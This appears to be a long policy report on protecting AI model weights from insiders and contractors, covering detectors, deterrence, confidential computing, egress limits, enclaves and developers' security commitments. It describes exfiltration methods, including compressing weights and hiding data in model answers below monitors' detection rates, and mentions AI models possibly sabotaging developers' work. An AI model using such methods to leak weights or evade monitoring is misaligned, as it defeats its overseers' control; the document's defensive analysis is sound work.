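Software can examine every session and react within seconds. The simplest detectors apply fixed rules, such as Google's comparison of badge scans with logins. Others learn what is normal for an account and flag departures from that. Microsoft combines fixed rules, statistics and machine learning, and some of its alerts trigger countermeasures automatically.

In 2025 and 2026, no AI developer or hosting provider seems to have published how many insiders its detectors caught, how many they missed or how many alarms were false. Companies rarely release logs of real insiders, so researchers often test detectors on simulated ones. A widely used dataset from Carnegie Mellon University, for example, covers the staff of a fictional company. A detector can score very well on such data by learning the simulator's patterns, so a high score is weak evidence that it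 would work on a real cluster. In the Ding case, which involved a real insider, Google's monitoring missed a year of uploads and then caught a later one within days.

As in screening, false alarms are the main practical difficulty. Suppose one of a year's 3,600 sessions is bad, and a detector catches 80% of bad sessions while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless ones. It would raise about 36 false alarms that year and have an 80% chance of catching the bad session. An expert can easily investigate that many alarms.

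The same 1% false-alarm rate would be unworkable if the detector judged single events, because a cluster that logs a million file accesses a day would produce about 10,000 false alarms. Sellers should therefore state whether a quoted false-alarm rate applies to events, sessions or people. Grouping events by session and comparing each session with its ticket reduces the number of alarms and gives the investigator something specific to ask the engineer about.

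Detectors that learn normal behaviour are hard to apply to contractors. A vendor's specialist who visits twice a year has little history to learn from, and emergency repairs look unusual even when they are legitimate. Fixed rules work better in these cases. A patient insider can also increase the size of transfers gradually, so that a learning detector comes to treat large ones as normal.

### When the threat of discovery deters

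Logs can prevent harm without catching anyone, if people expect them to. Let *G* be what a contractor would gain from a theft, *L* the loss they would suffer if caught, and *p* the chance of being caught and punished. A contractor who weighs only these stays honest if

*pL* > *G*.

If a theft would gain a contractor $200,000 and punishment would cost them the equivalent of $1 million, the chance of being caught has to exceed 20% to deter the theft. Auditing 5% of sessions gives only a 3% chance of catching a single theft, while auditing every session gives a 60% chance.

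False accusations weaken deterrence. If honest contractors are also punished with probability *q*, they expect to lose *qL*, and the condition for deterrence becomes (*p* − *q*)*L* > *G*. A company that dismisses people on an alarm alone therefore loses some of the benefit of its monitoring. Deterrence also depends more on what contractors believe *p* to be than on its true value, so a company should tell them that it audits sessions but not which ones.

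The penalty can be lighter than the crime suggests. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that Judge Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison, above the standard range of zero to six months. One Chinese company had offered him about $14,800 a month, plus a bonus and shares. Courts can be much harsher. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Bay Area Man Sentenced to Nearly 4 Years in Prison* describes an engineer who got 46 months for stealing missile-detection technology. A contractor cannot predict which sentence to expect, and may consider losing a career worse than either.

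Logs are a poor deterrent against people whom the law cannot reach or whom a state rewards or threatens. A North Korean working from Pyongyang under an American's name loses only a job and a false identity if the employer finds out, because US police cannot make an arrest there. An agent of a state may have been promised escape and a reward at home. If a state has threatened someone's family, the developer's penalties would have to outweigh what that person stands to lose by refusing. Logs are still useful in these cases for discovering and limiting the damage.

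Governments can also impose sanctions on those behind a theft. Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports that in October the State Department sanctioned Ding's company and four others connected to it. The sanctions came almost three years after Google discovered the uploads, and China's commerce ministry promised countermeasures. Companies cannot threaten such punishment themselves, and the experts consulted for *AI Security Priorities* ranked a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets as the top priority.

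### Objections from privacy and labour law

A session recording made to detect theft also shows how fast someone types, when they take breaks and perhaps a private message that appears on screen. Workers reasonably worry that managers will use these recordings to judge their performance. Constant monitoring may also drive away good engineers, who have other job offers.

Under the EU's data protection law, an employer needs a legal basis for monitoring workers, must tell them about it, and may not collect more data or keep it longer than the purpose requires. Consent is seldom a sufficient basis, because an employee can hardly refuse. The law also restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect a person, so a company that automatically blocks a contractor should have a human review the case before ending the contract. In Germany, a works council, which represents the employees, has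 a say before an employer introduces technology that can monitor their behaviour or performance.

US law gives employers much more freedom to monitor their own systems, with some limits. New York requires private employers to give new employees written notice of electronic monitoring, and federal labour law generally bars employers from spying on union organising.

Chains of subcontractors complicate this because the developer may want the recording, the host may make it, and an agency may employ the person in it. The contracts have to settle who informs the worker, who may watch the recording and who answers a request for a copy. A host with engineers in several countries may refuse to hand over recordings that identify them, which could be one reason Google's customers see an engineer's job family and country but not their name.

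The company can avoid much of the conflict between recording and privacy by recording only what happens through the gateway. The engineer is then working on somebody else's machine for a stated purpose, and the rest of the laptop stays private. The company can also require two people to approve opening a recording and forbid its use in performance reviews. Microsoft replaces customers' personal data in its logs with hashes before long-term storage. If the same name always produces the same hash, an investigator can still connect related entries without reading the name.

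Deciding how long to keep records is harder, because privacy law favours early deletion, while the Ding case is a reason to keep them for years. A company could more easily justify long storage of commands and file accesses by people who can reach model weights than long storage of video of everyone.

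## Technical limits that keep operators away from model weights

Session records can show who copied a developer's weights, but they cannot undo the copying. A developer can also build its systems so that the people who maintain them cannot read the weights, which leaves a supervisor with far less to judge.

### Confidential computing

An administrator can copy model weights from memory while the model runs, even if the stored weights are encrypted. Confidential computing uses hardware that keeps data encrypted or isolated while a program is working on it. The experts consulted for *AI Security Priorities* ranked it fourth in importance among the field's priorities.

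On a rented server with AI accelerators, the process has five steps:

1. The developer encrypts the weights on its own machines and gives the host only the encrypted copy. The key stays on a key server that the developer controls.
2. The host starts a *confidential virtual machine*, whose memory the main processor encrypts with keys that the hypervisor never has. According to *C8s* (2026), a design for confidential clusters, the processor also calculates a fingerprint of the firmware, the operating system and the programs the machine will run.
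3. The processor puts this fingerprint into a report and signs it with a key derived from a secret inside the hardware. This is *attestation*, a cryptographic proof of which software a machine is running. The accelerator adds its own report, which shows that it is in protected mode.
4. The developer's key server checks the signatures and compares the fingerprint with a list of software that the developer has approved. If everything matches, it sends the key over an encrypted connection that ends inside the confidential machine.
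5. The machine decrypts the weights in its protected memory and encrypts them again for the short trip to the accelerator. The accelerator decrypts them inside its own protected memory, which the host cannot read.

The host's staff can still do most of their work, but they handle only encrypted weights. A storage engineer who copies a checkpoint, or a control-plane engineer who attaches the storage volume to another machine, gets data that is useless without the key. If someone alters the software image the server starts from, the fingerprint changes and the key server withholds the key. In the example of the failing storage node, the supervisor would no longer need to worry much about where the engineer copies the checkpoint, though the engineer could still delete it.

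Attestation shows which code a machine loaded but not whether that code is correct, a limit noted in *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on the chip maker AMD's version of the technology. If an approved program has a flaw that writes the weights to an unprotected disk, the fingerprint will match and the key server will release the key. The developer has to inspect each program before approving it, and again after every update.

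How much confidential computing slows a server depends heavily on the set-up. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared one server with the protection on and off. The protected server handled about 1% to 3% less work when configured well, and 30% to 40% less with standard software. On a cluster that costs $1 billion a year, a 2% loss wastes $20 million and a 35% loss $350 million. Asad and Grunseid work for a vendor of confidential computing, but their larger figure is a useful warning against turning the feature on without adjusting anything else.

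*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) traces the performance loss on protected servers to two causes. The first is a fixed delay each time the main processor hands work to the accelerator, which matters less when the server answers many requests together. The second is overhead that grows with the encrypted traffic between accelerators. Large training runs involve a lot of this traffic, so a test on one server cannot show the performance loss across thousands of accelerators. Earlier studies cited in the paper also found that protected servers take longer to swap one model for another.

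### Hosts whose staff cannot log in

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, says it has removed its own staff's access to customers' data. Its modern servers run on the Nitro System, a combination of Amazon's own chips and a very small hypervisor. According to AWS, nobody, however senior, can log in to these servers or read the memory of a customer's virtual machine. Operators maintain the servers through a fixed set of logged commands, none of which gives access to customers' data. AWS makes a similar claim for its managed version of Kubernetes, a widely used control-plane program.

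If the claim is right, it removes a large group of people from the developer's worries, but outsiders have checked it only in part.

AWS hired NCC Group, a British security consultancy, to review Nitro's design. Redford and Kuan (2023), in *Bewertung der Sicherheitsaussagen bezüglich der AWS Nitro System APIs*, the German edition of the review, found that the design supported all seven claims AWS had asked about, including that servers run only tested and signed software and that staff cannot install code on them directly. The reviewers also reported that the design has no emergency procedure for bypassing the protections. They compared a malicious operator's potential harm to that of a minor hardware failure.

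In *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities*, Liguori presented Redford and Kuan's review as confirmation of the company's claims. But the reviewers worked mostly from interviews with Nitro's engineers and AWS's own documents. They ran no practical tests and did not assess the hypervisor, the firmware, the Nitro cards or the physical security of the buildings. Their review is good evidence that the design would keep staff out if AWS built it as described, but much weaker evidence that AWS did so.

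AWS has since produced stronger evidence for one component. In *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, Saidi describes a small part of the hypervisor that controls all access to virtual machines' memory. AWS has proved mathematically that this part keeps one customer's data away from other customers and from operators. Unlike testing, which checks only some cases, the proof covers every case of starting, running and shutting down a virtual machine. It assumes that the hardware and the compiler (which translates the source code) work correctly. It applies to servers with Graviton5, Amazon's general-purpose processor, and does not appear to cover what happens inside an AI accelerator. AWS plans to let third parties inspect the code and the proofs.

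Locking out operators makes some repairs harder. When a rare fault appears, AWS's engineers cannot investigate it on the live server and must work with the customer to reproduce it on separate test hardware. AWS concedes that this can be less convenient but gives no figures for the delay. The problem might be worse for an AI developer than for most customers, because some faults appear only when thousands of accelerators run together, and no test bench is that large.

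### How long the weights take to leave

An *egress limit* caps how much data can leave a protected network in a given time. It exploits the size of the weights, so it can slow down even a thief who controls every server behind it. For a model with *N* parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights), stored at *b* bytes each, the copying time in seconds is

*T* = 8*Nb* / (*cr*),

where *r* is the outgoing rate in bits per second and *c* is the factor by which the thief has compressed the file. A model with one trillion parameters at two bytes each takes up 2 terabytes. The table compares it with 100 megabytes of source code.

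| Outgoing rate | Weights, uncompressed | Compressed 4 times | Compressed 16 times | Source code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 27 minutes | 7 minutes | 2 minutes | Under a second |
| 100 megabits a second | 44 hours | 11 hours | 3 hours | 8 seconds |
| 1 megabit a second | 185 days | 46 days | 12 days | 13 minutes |

The limit only delays a theft, so someone still has to notice it before the copying finishes. If the developer has a chance *p* of noticing on any day, the thief finishes undetected with probability (1 − *p*)^*T*, where *T* is now in days. At 1 megabit a second and a 1% daily chance of detection, a thief who copies the uncompressed weights succeeds about 16% of the time. Sixteenfold compression raises the success rate to 89%.

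How far a thief can compress a frontier model is uncertain. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, note that developers already shrink models to as little as a quarter of their size with little loss, in a form that still runs efficiently. A thief can compress a model further by accepting a form that must be rebuilt and retrained before it runs. Brown and colleagues compressed a 1.5-billion-parameter model this way to about one-sixteenth of its size. After retraining, it scored 54.9% on a standard knowledge test, compared with 56.5% for the original.

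Their larger test had worse results. A model with 7 billion parameters fell from 70.5% to 48.5% when they compressed it about 11 times, though they also retrained it on only a twentieth as much text. They suggest that still larger models may compress better, but for a model with 70 billion parameters they measured only how closely the rebuilt numbers matched the originals, not how well the model worked. A developer setting a limit should therefore assume at least fourfold compression and treat sixteenfold as possible.

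The limit also has to be high enough for the model's answers to get out. Brown and colleagues estimate that a user who receives ten pages of text a day accounts for 240,000 bits. For 100 million such users, that averages about 280 megabits a second, enough to carry 2 terabytes in 16 hours. The developer could split the service among 100 clusters, each limited to 2.8 megabits a second, so copying the weights from any one cluster would take 67 days. But all the clusters hold the same weights, so someone with rights over every cluster could take a different part from each. The developer therefore has to monitor the total data leaving all the clusters and restrict how many clusters one person can administer.

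Video makes the problem much harder. By the same estimates, a user who also receives pictures, half an hour of speech and half an hour of video needs more than 38,000 times as much data as one who only reads text. A data limit tight enough to protect the weights would make such a service impossible, unless the developer generates the video on separate machines that do not hold the language model.

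Anthropic has said more about egress limits than any other developer. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes its limits as preliminary and does not give a rate. Anthropic expects the limits to become low enough over time that a thief would find it very difficult to copy the weights before someone noticed. To set them up, the company also had to find out what data was leaving its systems and why, which improved its detection of intruders. It requires the partners that host its models to have equivalent security, but the controls it lists for them do not include egress limits. The list is incomplete, so the partners may have such limits anyway.

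OpenAI wrote in 2024 that its research environment allows outgoing traffic only to approved internet addresses. This restricts where data can go but not how much, so a thief who controls an approved destination could still copy weights quickly. Limits on destination and volume work best together.

A thief might also hide data in the model's ordinary answers, which any limit on outgoing data has to let through. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes a separate server that checks whether the model would really have produced those answers. It estimates that a two-day theft would take more than a year if the thief had to avoid detection. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) reports tests of a related method on four models. Within 250 responses, the method failed to detect some hidden messages that carried only a few hundredths of a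 bit per token.

That rate is harmless for weights but not for smaller secrets. Leaking 2 terabytes of weights at 0.03 bits per token would take more than 500 trillion tokens, while a 256-bit encryption key would take about 8,500, the length of a long article. If the key opens a stored copy of the weights, a thief who already has that copy from a discarded disk can decrypt it despite the egress limit.

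A hidden mark in the weights could at least help investigators after a theft. Brown and colleagues embedded 128 bits in a model's weights, enough to record when and where the developer installed that copy. Adding the mark took about a tenth of a second, and they could still read it after further training. They did not test whether a thief who looked for the mark could remove it. A developer that gave each host a differently marked copy could tell from a stolen model which host's staff and suppliers to investigate first.

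### Weight Enclaves

The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues combines several of these limits. It calls the most protected part of a developer's network a *Weight Enclave*. The enclave contains the machines that train, run or study a protected model, and sits inside a larger network that has no connection to the internet.

Only code that the developer has tested and cryptographically signed may run in an enclave. The accelerators must check the signature themselves, so an administrator of the surrounding server cannot make them run anything else. The draft also prohibits interactive coding, so nobody can open a session on an enclave machine and try out new commands. Hardware at the boundary caps outgoing data, and even someone who takes over every server inside can't raise the cap by changing a setting.

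Under this arrangement, a vendor's engineer could not log in to the failing storage node, even with an escort. They would read the fault reports, write a repair program and send it to the developer, whose staff would test, sign and run it. The developer's reviewers would see the whole program before it ran, whereas Microsoft's escorts had to judge commands during a session.

This arrangement slows repairs. If finding a fault takes five attempts, and each attempt needs a new program that takes two hours to test and review, the repair takes more than ten hours. An engineer with a live session might have finished in one. Diagnostic programs that the developer has signed in advance would shorten repairs for common faults. No developer seems to have published repair times for a system that works this way.

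The draft does not yet specify a cap on outgoing data, only that it should be low enough to make stealing the weights infeasible within an acceptable time. It assumes that the weights are much larger than everything the enclave needs to send out, and calls for other controls where they are not. Developers can save outgoing capacity by removing a model's intermediate reasoning before an answer leaves the enclave. They can also move into the enclave any system that needs a lot of data from the model.

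Each enclave has to fit within a single facility, and transfers above the cap have to travel on encrypted drives. Thiergart and colleagues concede that this may rule out training one model across several sites, because the sites would need to exchange large amounts of data over a network. The drives also need a courier, who couldn't read a stolen drive without the key but could get the whole model by colluding with one of the key's custodians.

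Experiments that AI models write and run by themselves take place outside the enclave, because human reviewers could not keep up with them. Research that involves examining a protected model's internals has to run inside the enclave, under its strict rules. Researchers will probably find this frustrating, because much of their work consists of small code changes that they want to try immediately.

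Current accelerators do not meet all of the draft's requirements. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, memory protection depends partly on the server's main processor, while the draft requires the accelerator to enforce it alone. Signed operations that are legitimate individually could also leak weights in combination, for example if one copies a block of memory and another sends a result to the network. The chip could allow only approved sequences of operations, or programmers could merge the operations into larger blocks and check each block as a whole. Thiergart and colleagues consider both approaches promising but leave open whether they will work for real training.

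### Technicians with physical access

Confidential computing is weakest against the people who can open the server. In October 2025, researchers from Purdue University and Georgia Tech disclosed *TEE.fail*, an attack that uses a cheap device attached inside a running machine. SecurityWeek reports that it can extract secret keys from the protected environments of Intel's and AMD's processors. Some of these keys sign attestation reports. An attacker with a stolen signing key can make an unprotected machine pass as a protected one. The weakness extends to Nvidia's accelerators because their protection relies on the processor's report. Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) lists three recent generations of its server processors among the platforms the research covers.

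Chip makers' commercial threat models exclude physical attacks. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objects that these are exactly the attacks the hardware is supposed to stop. The disagreement arises because, as the AMD primer explains, confidential computing is designed on the assumption that the host can't be trusted to run the software but can be trusted to guard the building. The same company usually does both. A developer that buys confidential computing as protection against its host therefore still has to trust the host's technicians.

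The attack is not easy for a lone technician, because it also requires control of the server's operating system and therefore an administrator's rights or help. Locked racks, cameras and a rule against working alone on a live machine would make the attack harder, but only if people follow the procedures. NSA staff, for example, left racks unlocked.

*TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes adding an organisation's endorsement to the chip's own attestation to reduce the risk of physical attacks. This would help if the organisation guards its machines well, but the developer would again rely on people. The SL5 draft calls for accelerators that detect tampering, and suggests they could then erase their secrets. The experts consulted for *AI Security Priorities* ranked a related idea, a tamper-proof hardware module for weights, eighth in importance.

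### Updates, signatures and sabotage

Most of these protections depend on firmware, so anyone who can change it may be able to switch them off. *FAARM* (2025) describes how malicious firmware on Arm's Mali graphics processors could leak data from protected memory or silently alter an AI model's answers. Mali chips are common in phones, not data centres, so the paper illustrates this kind of risk but does not show a flaw in the accelerators used to train frontier models.

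The SL5 draft requires accelerators to reject any firmware that the manufacturer has not signed. This would stop a host's technician from installing a doctored version, but not an engineer at the manufacturer from slipping a weakness into an official update. The developer can examine an update before accepting it, but may not have the source code, and the delay could leave a known security hole open.

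The developer's own signature has the same limitation. A signature proves only that someone approved the code, and in the tests of AI reviewers described earlier, each reviewer missed 9% to 15% of planted attacks. Whoever holds the signing key can also skip the review, so developers should require dual authorization for signing.

Sabotage often requires no access to readable weights. Encrypting checkpoints makes it no harder for a contractor to delete them or cut the power. Attestation helps detect a replaced training program, because the replacement has a different fingerprint. But the fingerprint may not cover the training data, and a contractor who corrupts the data can damage the model while every machine passes its checks.

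### When staff want a way in

The pressure to bypass these protections will be strongest when a large cluster is idle and the engineers who could fix it cannot inspect it. A manager who has lost two days of training may well ask for an exception.

Temporary exceptions to access controls tend to outlast the emergencies that prompted them. In 2025 Anthropic said it still had to reduce the exceptions and bypasses to its controls, but it did not say how many there were or whether any concerned the weights. Other companies presumably have exceptions that they have not mentioned.

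Suppose a data centre that limits outbound traffic to 1 megabit a second is flooding, and the developer wants to move a 2-terabyte checkpoint elsewhere. The transfer would take about half a year. If two people can raise the limit in software, they can move the checkpoint to safety within an hour, but a thief would need only those two people's accounts to steal it. If the limit is fixed in hardware, somebody has to carry the checkpoint out on encrypted drives. The developer could avoid this choice by sending an encrypted copy to another site after each important stage of training.

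Many processors have a debug mode that lets engineers inspect protected memory, and the attestation report shows whether it is on. If it is, a properly configured key server withholds the key that decrypts the weights unless its administrators make an exception. Engineers can often avoid needing one by loading random numbers in place of the real weights, because many hardware and network faults don't depend on the weights' values. This doesn't work for faults that appear only late in a real training run, so engineers will ask for exceptions to debug those.

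### The people who still need watching

Each limit removes the need to watch one group for theft and increases the importance of another.

| Limit | Who can no longer easily copy the weights | Who could still defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted checkpoints | Storage engineers, people who handle old disks | Administrators of the key server |
| Confidential computing | The host's system administrators | Chip makers' firmware engineers, technicians working with an administrator, whoever approves the software list |
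| A host without operator access | The host's ordinary operators | The engineers who write and sign the host's software |
| An egress limit | Anyone who depends on the network | Whoever can change the limit, people who can carry out a drive |
| Signed code only | Engineers who used to type commands | Reviewers and holders of the signing key |

Technical limits can greatly reduce the number of contractors who can reach the weights. In the invented screening example, cutting that number from 200 to 20 would lower the chance that at least one of them is hostile from about one in ten to about one in a hundred. But each of the 20 has more power than before, because one bad signature can reach every machine in the cluster on the same day.

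Close supervision of so few people is affordable. If they make 60 changes a month and two experts each spend three hours on every change, the reviews take 360 hours a month, or between two and three full-time jobs. A developer can arrange this for changes that its own staff sign. But the people who sign a chip maker's firmware or a host's hypervisor work for other companies, which seldom let a customer see how they review a change or who approved it.

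## What AI developers promise and what AI security standards propose

Outsiders can rarely inspect how AI developers and their hosting companies supervise people with access to model weights, so they have to rely mostly on what the companies publish and on standards that describe good protection. Many of these documents use a scale that RAND introduced in its 2024 study of how to protect weights. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, RAND's researchers mapped 38 ways to attack a developer and estimated how feasible each would be.

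They derived five security levels from this. A developer at level 1 can probably stop amateurs, at level 2 professionals who make a moderate effort, and at level 3 cybercrime gangs and insiders. Level 4 should withstand the ordinary operations of the most capable states, and level 5 their top-priority operations. Level 3, the first to cover insiders, is roughly where the Financial Times placed OpenAI and Anthropic. A contractor recruited by a foreign intelligence service is harder to stop than the insiders level 3 covers, because the service can supply tools, money and a plan.

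### Promises from the largest developers

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, ties its plans to RAND's scale. The September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* recommends level 2 for a model that could significantly help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, level 3 for one that could greatly speed up AI research, and level 4 for one that could automate such research. RAND's definition of level 2 does not include protection against insiders, so a model that is dangerous only because it could help make weapons would not need that protection.

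In its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025), Microsoft promises to protect the weights of models it rates high-risk against most cybercrime groups and insider threats. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists least-privilege access and continuous monitoring among its security controls. In its *Frontier AI Framework* (2025), Meta plans to restrict a high-risk model to a core research team. xAI, the predecessor of SpaceXAI, wrote in 2025 that its security was good enough to stop a motivated thief who does not work for a state.

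These promises do not make clear what any of the companies does about contractors. "Insider threats" could mean only a company's own staff, or everyone with a badge, including contractors. A core research team doesn't maintain the machines its model runs on, so someone else still has to do work such as replacing disks. Microsoft also rents computers to other developers, but its framework covers only its own models.

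Anthropic has published more detail than most developers. Its policy history (Anthropic, 2026) includes security plans from October 2024, which the company called non-binding. The plans extended its earlier idea of temporary, approved access to cover model weights, and added confirmation on a hardware device. The company also planned to plant fake model weights on its systems and hire testers to act as malicious insiders.

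Fake weights work well for supervising contractors because a supervisor can understand the alarm without knowing about storage. An engineer who opens a fake checkpoint that no ticket mentions needs to explain why. Fake weights work less well during a repair that copies a whole disk, because an honest engineer would copy the fake file along with the real ones.

### The insiders Anthropic excluded in May 2025

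Anthropic groups its protections into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, which are separate from RAND's levels. Its ASL-3 security standard was meant to make its systems "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". In the version of Anthropic's policy that took effect on May 14, 2025, these attackers included criminal groups, terrorists, corporate espionage teams and the company's own employees. The standard did not cover states that specifically target Anthropic.

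The May version also changed a footnote to exclude more insiders from the standard. Until then, Anthropic had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new footnote excluded all state-compromised insiders and all "sophisticated" insiders, defined as those who have persistent access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. The standard still covered "basic" insiders, who have no persistent access and cannot request temporary access.

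The word "sophisticated" is misleading, because the definition depends on access, not skill. Someone who can request an hour of access to a server that runs Claude is a sophisticated insider, even if they have little skill at theft. The exclusion therefore applies to the people whom just-in-time access is supposed to control. It also covers an honest engineer whom a foreign government has threatened.

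Anthropic gave its reasons in the policy's list of changes, reprinted in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The company was mainly worried that a model could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. That danger is greatest when large numbers of people can use the model without its safeguards, and Anthropic thought this more likely to result from a *universal jailbreak*, a trick that defeats the safeguards for everyone, than from theft. It added that employees did not change the risk much, because relatively few might be able to steal the weights. For models that can do AI research, it worried more about the models sabotaging the company's work than about theft.

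The argument about jailbreaks is reasonable as a ranking of dangers, but one thief can do more damage than it accounts for. A developer can fix a jailbreak once it discovers it, but it cannot recall stolen weights. The argument from small numbers has a similar weakness, since a single employee is enough to steal the weights.

Anthropic made the change in the same month it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3. A company that could not meet its standard in time would have had a motive to lower it. No public evidence shows that this was the reason, but outsiders could not check whether Anthropic would have met the older standard.

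Anthropic still had controls on these people after excluding them from the standard. The two-party authorization it announced that month restricts employees who can request access to weights. But Anthropic could now release a model without first showing that its protections would stop them.

### Whether a host's technician is an insider

The footnote didn't say whose staff could be insiders. In November 2025 Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* that this matters a great deal, because a developer's weights are at most as secure as the companies that host them. Anthropic had promised to withstand corporate espionage teams, which Habryka took to include teams at its own hosts. He thought Anthropic's protections would probably fail against those teams, which would put the company in breach of its policy.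 He conceded that the commitment was slightly ambiguous.

The promise depends on the definition of "insider". The table shows whether the May 2025 standard would cover each of four people under three possible readings of the term.

| Person who tries to steal the weights | Only Anthropic's staff are insiders | Anyone with access to the machines is an insider | Anyone authorised to handle the weights is an insider |
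|---|---|---|---|
| An Anthropic recruiter with no access to the machines | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| An Anthropic researcher who can request access to weights | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded |
| A host's technician who services the machines and secretly works for a corporate espionage team | Covered | Excluded | Covered |
| A host's engineer who is authorised to handle weights and works for the same team | Covered | Excluded | Excluded |

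Habryka's narrow reading fits the list of attackers, where Anthropic wrote "internal employees". It also fits Anthropic's reason for the exclusion, that only a small number of employees could steal the weights. That reason does not apply to a host's staff, because Anthropic does not choose them and may not know how many there are.

The broader readings are closer to how security specialists use the word "insider". The US cybersecurity agency CISA defines an insider as anyone who has or had authorised access to an organisation's resources, and its examples include contractors, vendors and repair workers. The footnote's definition also refers to access to "systems that process model weights", which a host's technicians have. But if those technicians all count as sophisticated insiders, the standard contained no commitment about the people who maintain the machines.

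The danger may also be unrealistic. A cloud company that stole from a customer would risk prosecution and the loss of its other customers' trust, and Anthropic alone is an enormous customer of Google and Amazon. No public evidence suggests that any host has tried. Theft by a rogue employee of the host is more plausible than official theft, but the standard is weakest against an employee who acts alone. Under the narrow reading, that person is neither an "internal employee" nor part of an espionage team, so the list may not cover them.

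Technical limits could make the argument less important. If a host has removed its operators' access, as Amazon says it has, it hardly matters what the policy calls those operators, except for technicians who can open the hardware.

### What Anthropic's policy says now

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and the version in force since July 8 no longer contains the footnote or any list of attackers. Anthropic found fixed lists of controls too rigid for future models, so the policy now describes the argument a developer should be able to make, for instance that thieves will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. This makes the definition of an insider less important, but it also means nobody outside the company can tell which contractors the protections should stop.

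The policy separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic itself will maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. The strongest language about insiders is in the industry recommendations, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. They apply once AI can automate or dramatically accelerate AI research. At that point, even malicious insiders with the highest level of access should not be able to use a developer's models to cause a catastrophe. Developers would need controls on "employees and contractors", including the chief executive.

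In an amended securities filing in November 2026, Anthropic said that it had met this threshold because of what it expected from future models. By Anthropic's account, the industry has therefore reached the stage at which developers should be able to withstand their most privileged insiders. Anthropic has promised to do this itself only if certain conditions hold, such as strong evidence that every competitor with a similar model already has strong safety measures.

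The recommendations call for security roughly at RAND's level 4, except that companies all subject to a credible safety regime would not need to treat one another as threats to their model weights. Google and Microsoft host Anthropic's models and compete with it, so under such a regime Anthropic might no longer have to plan for theft by either company.

Anthropic's concrete goals are in a separate roadmap, which it updates more often. In October 2026 Anthropic (2026) added goals for the physical security of data centres and the security of its computing platform, explaining that it was building more data centres of its own and using more *bare-metal* machines, on which the customer installs the lowest layers of software itself. On these machines, a host's administrators lack the control that a hypervisor would give them. But a developer with its own buildings has to find, screen and supervise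 the electricians and disk technicians whom the host used to employ.

Anthropic also wants what it calls "eyes on everything" by January 1, 2027. It would keep central records of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by people or AI models. The goal covers the company's internal environment, so its AI could search a host's login records only if the host shared them.

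In February 2026, Anthropic considered a list of ambitious projects that included continuous vetting of people in high-risk roles. According to Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), the company instead chose a small-scale trial of how its work would go under extreme security and a method for checking that a model's answers come from the right weights. Anthropic may still vet people continuously, since the list described experiments rather than existing practice.

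These goals are not binding, but Anthropic has to report on them. It publishes a risk report every three to six months and must describe any noteworthy change in its protections. The August 2026 report disclosed a gap in the filters that stop Claude from helping with biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the filters did not run on contractors' chats from May 2025, when Anthropic introduced the filters, until April 2026, although they applied to the public. These contractors were probably paid to judge the model's answers, not to repair servers.

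Anthropic's staff can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously, and the company promises to protect them from retaliation. The promise refers to staff, so a host's technician who notices an unlocked rack may have to tell a manager at the host, who might not pass the warning on. Microsoft's anonymous escort reported problems for years by a similar route.

### Security Level 5

Thiergart and colleagues wrote the SL5 draft to defend against attackers at the top of RAND's scale, who they assume can mount an operation comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. They belong to the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project founded in March 2025. They thank security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI for their contributions, but those people took part as individuals, and the acknowledgment does not mean that either company has adopted the draft.

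The draft sorts everyone who works for a developer into five sensitivity levels by what they can access. Level 1 covers people with ordinary corporate access, and level 5 covers custodians of the model weights. Everyone fills in a long disclosure form modelled on the one the US government uses for security clearances, and the other requirements become stricter at higher levels.

| Sensitivity level | Vetting | What the person has to accept |
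|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Disclosure form and basic checks | A confidentiality agreement and monitoring |
| 3 | Disclosure form and deeper checks | Also reporting foreign contacts and limits on second jobs |
| 4 | Also interviews with the person and with referees | Also giving notice of travel and working under dual authorization |
| 5 | The same, with the most intensive monitoring afterwards | Also special rules for custodians and restrictions after leaving |

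The developer repeats the screening every 18 months at level 1 and every 13 months at level 5. That is a small difference for such different jobs, so the higher levels depend more on continuous monitoring to detect a sudden debt or a change in behaviour. If monitoring raises an alarm, the developer can suspend the person's access and rescreen them early.

The draft's levels also apply to outside hardware developers who can affect critical components. The draft requires an AI developer's suppliers to pass the developer's security terms on to their own subcontractors. This requirement addresses long subcontracting chains where nobody near the top knows the technician's name, but it relies on bargaining power that AI developers seldom have over chip makers.

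The strictest rules apply in *Red Zones*, the hardened rooms that contain every machine and workstation on the protected network. Only people at level 5 may enter without an escort. Everyone else, including vendors and people at level 4, needs a level 5 escort for the whole visit, and the developer logs what they do. Two authorised people must be present at all times, a rule called two-person integrity.

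This arrangement is much stronger than Microsoft's digital escorts. The protected network is isolated, so a vendor's engineer cannot dictate commands from another country and must come to the building, where the escort can check the engineer's face against an identity document and see which cable goes into which port. An escort at level 5 has also passed the strictest vetting a private company can offer.

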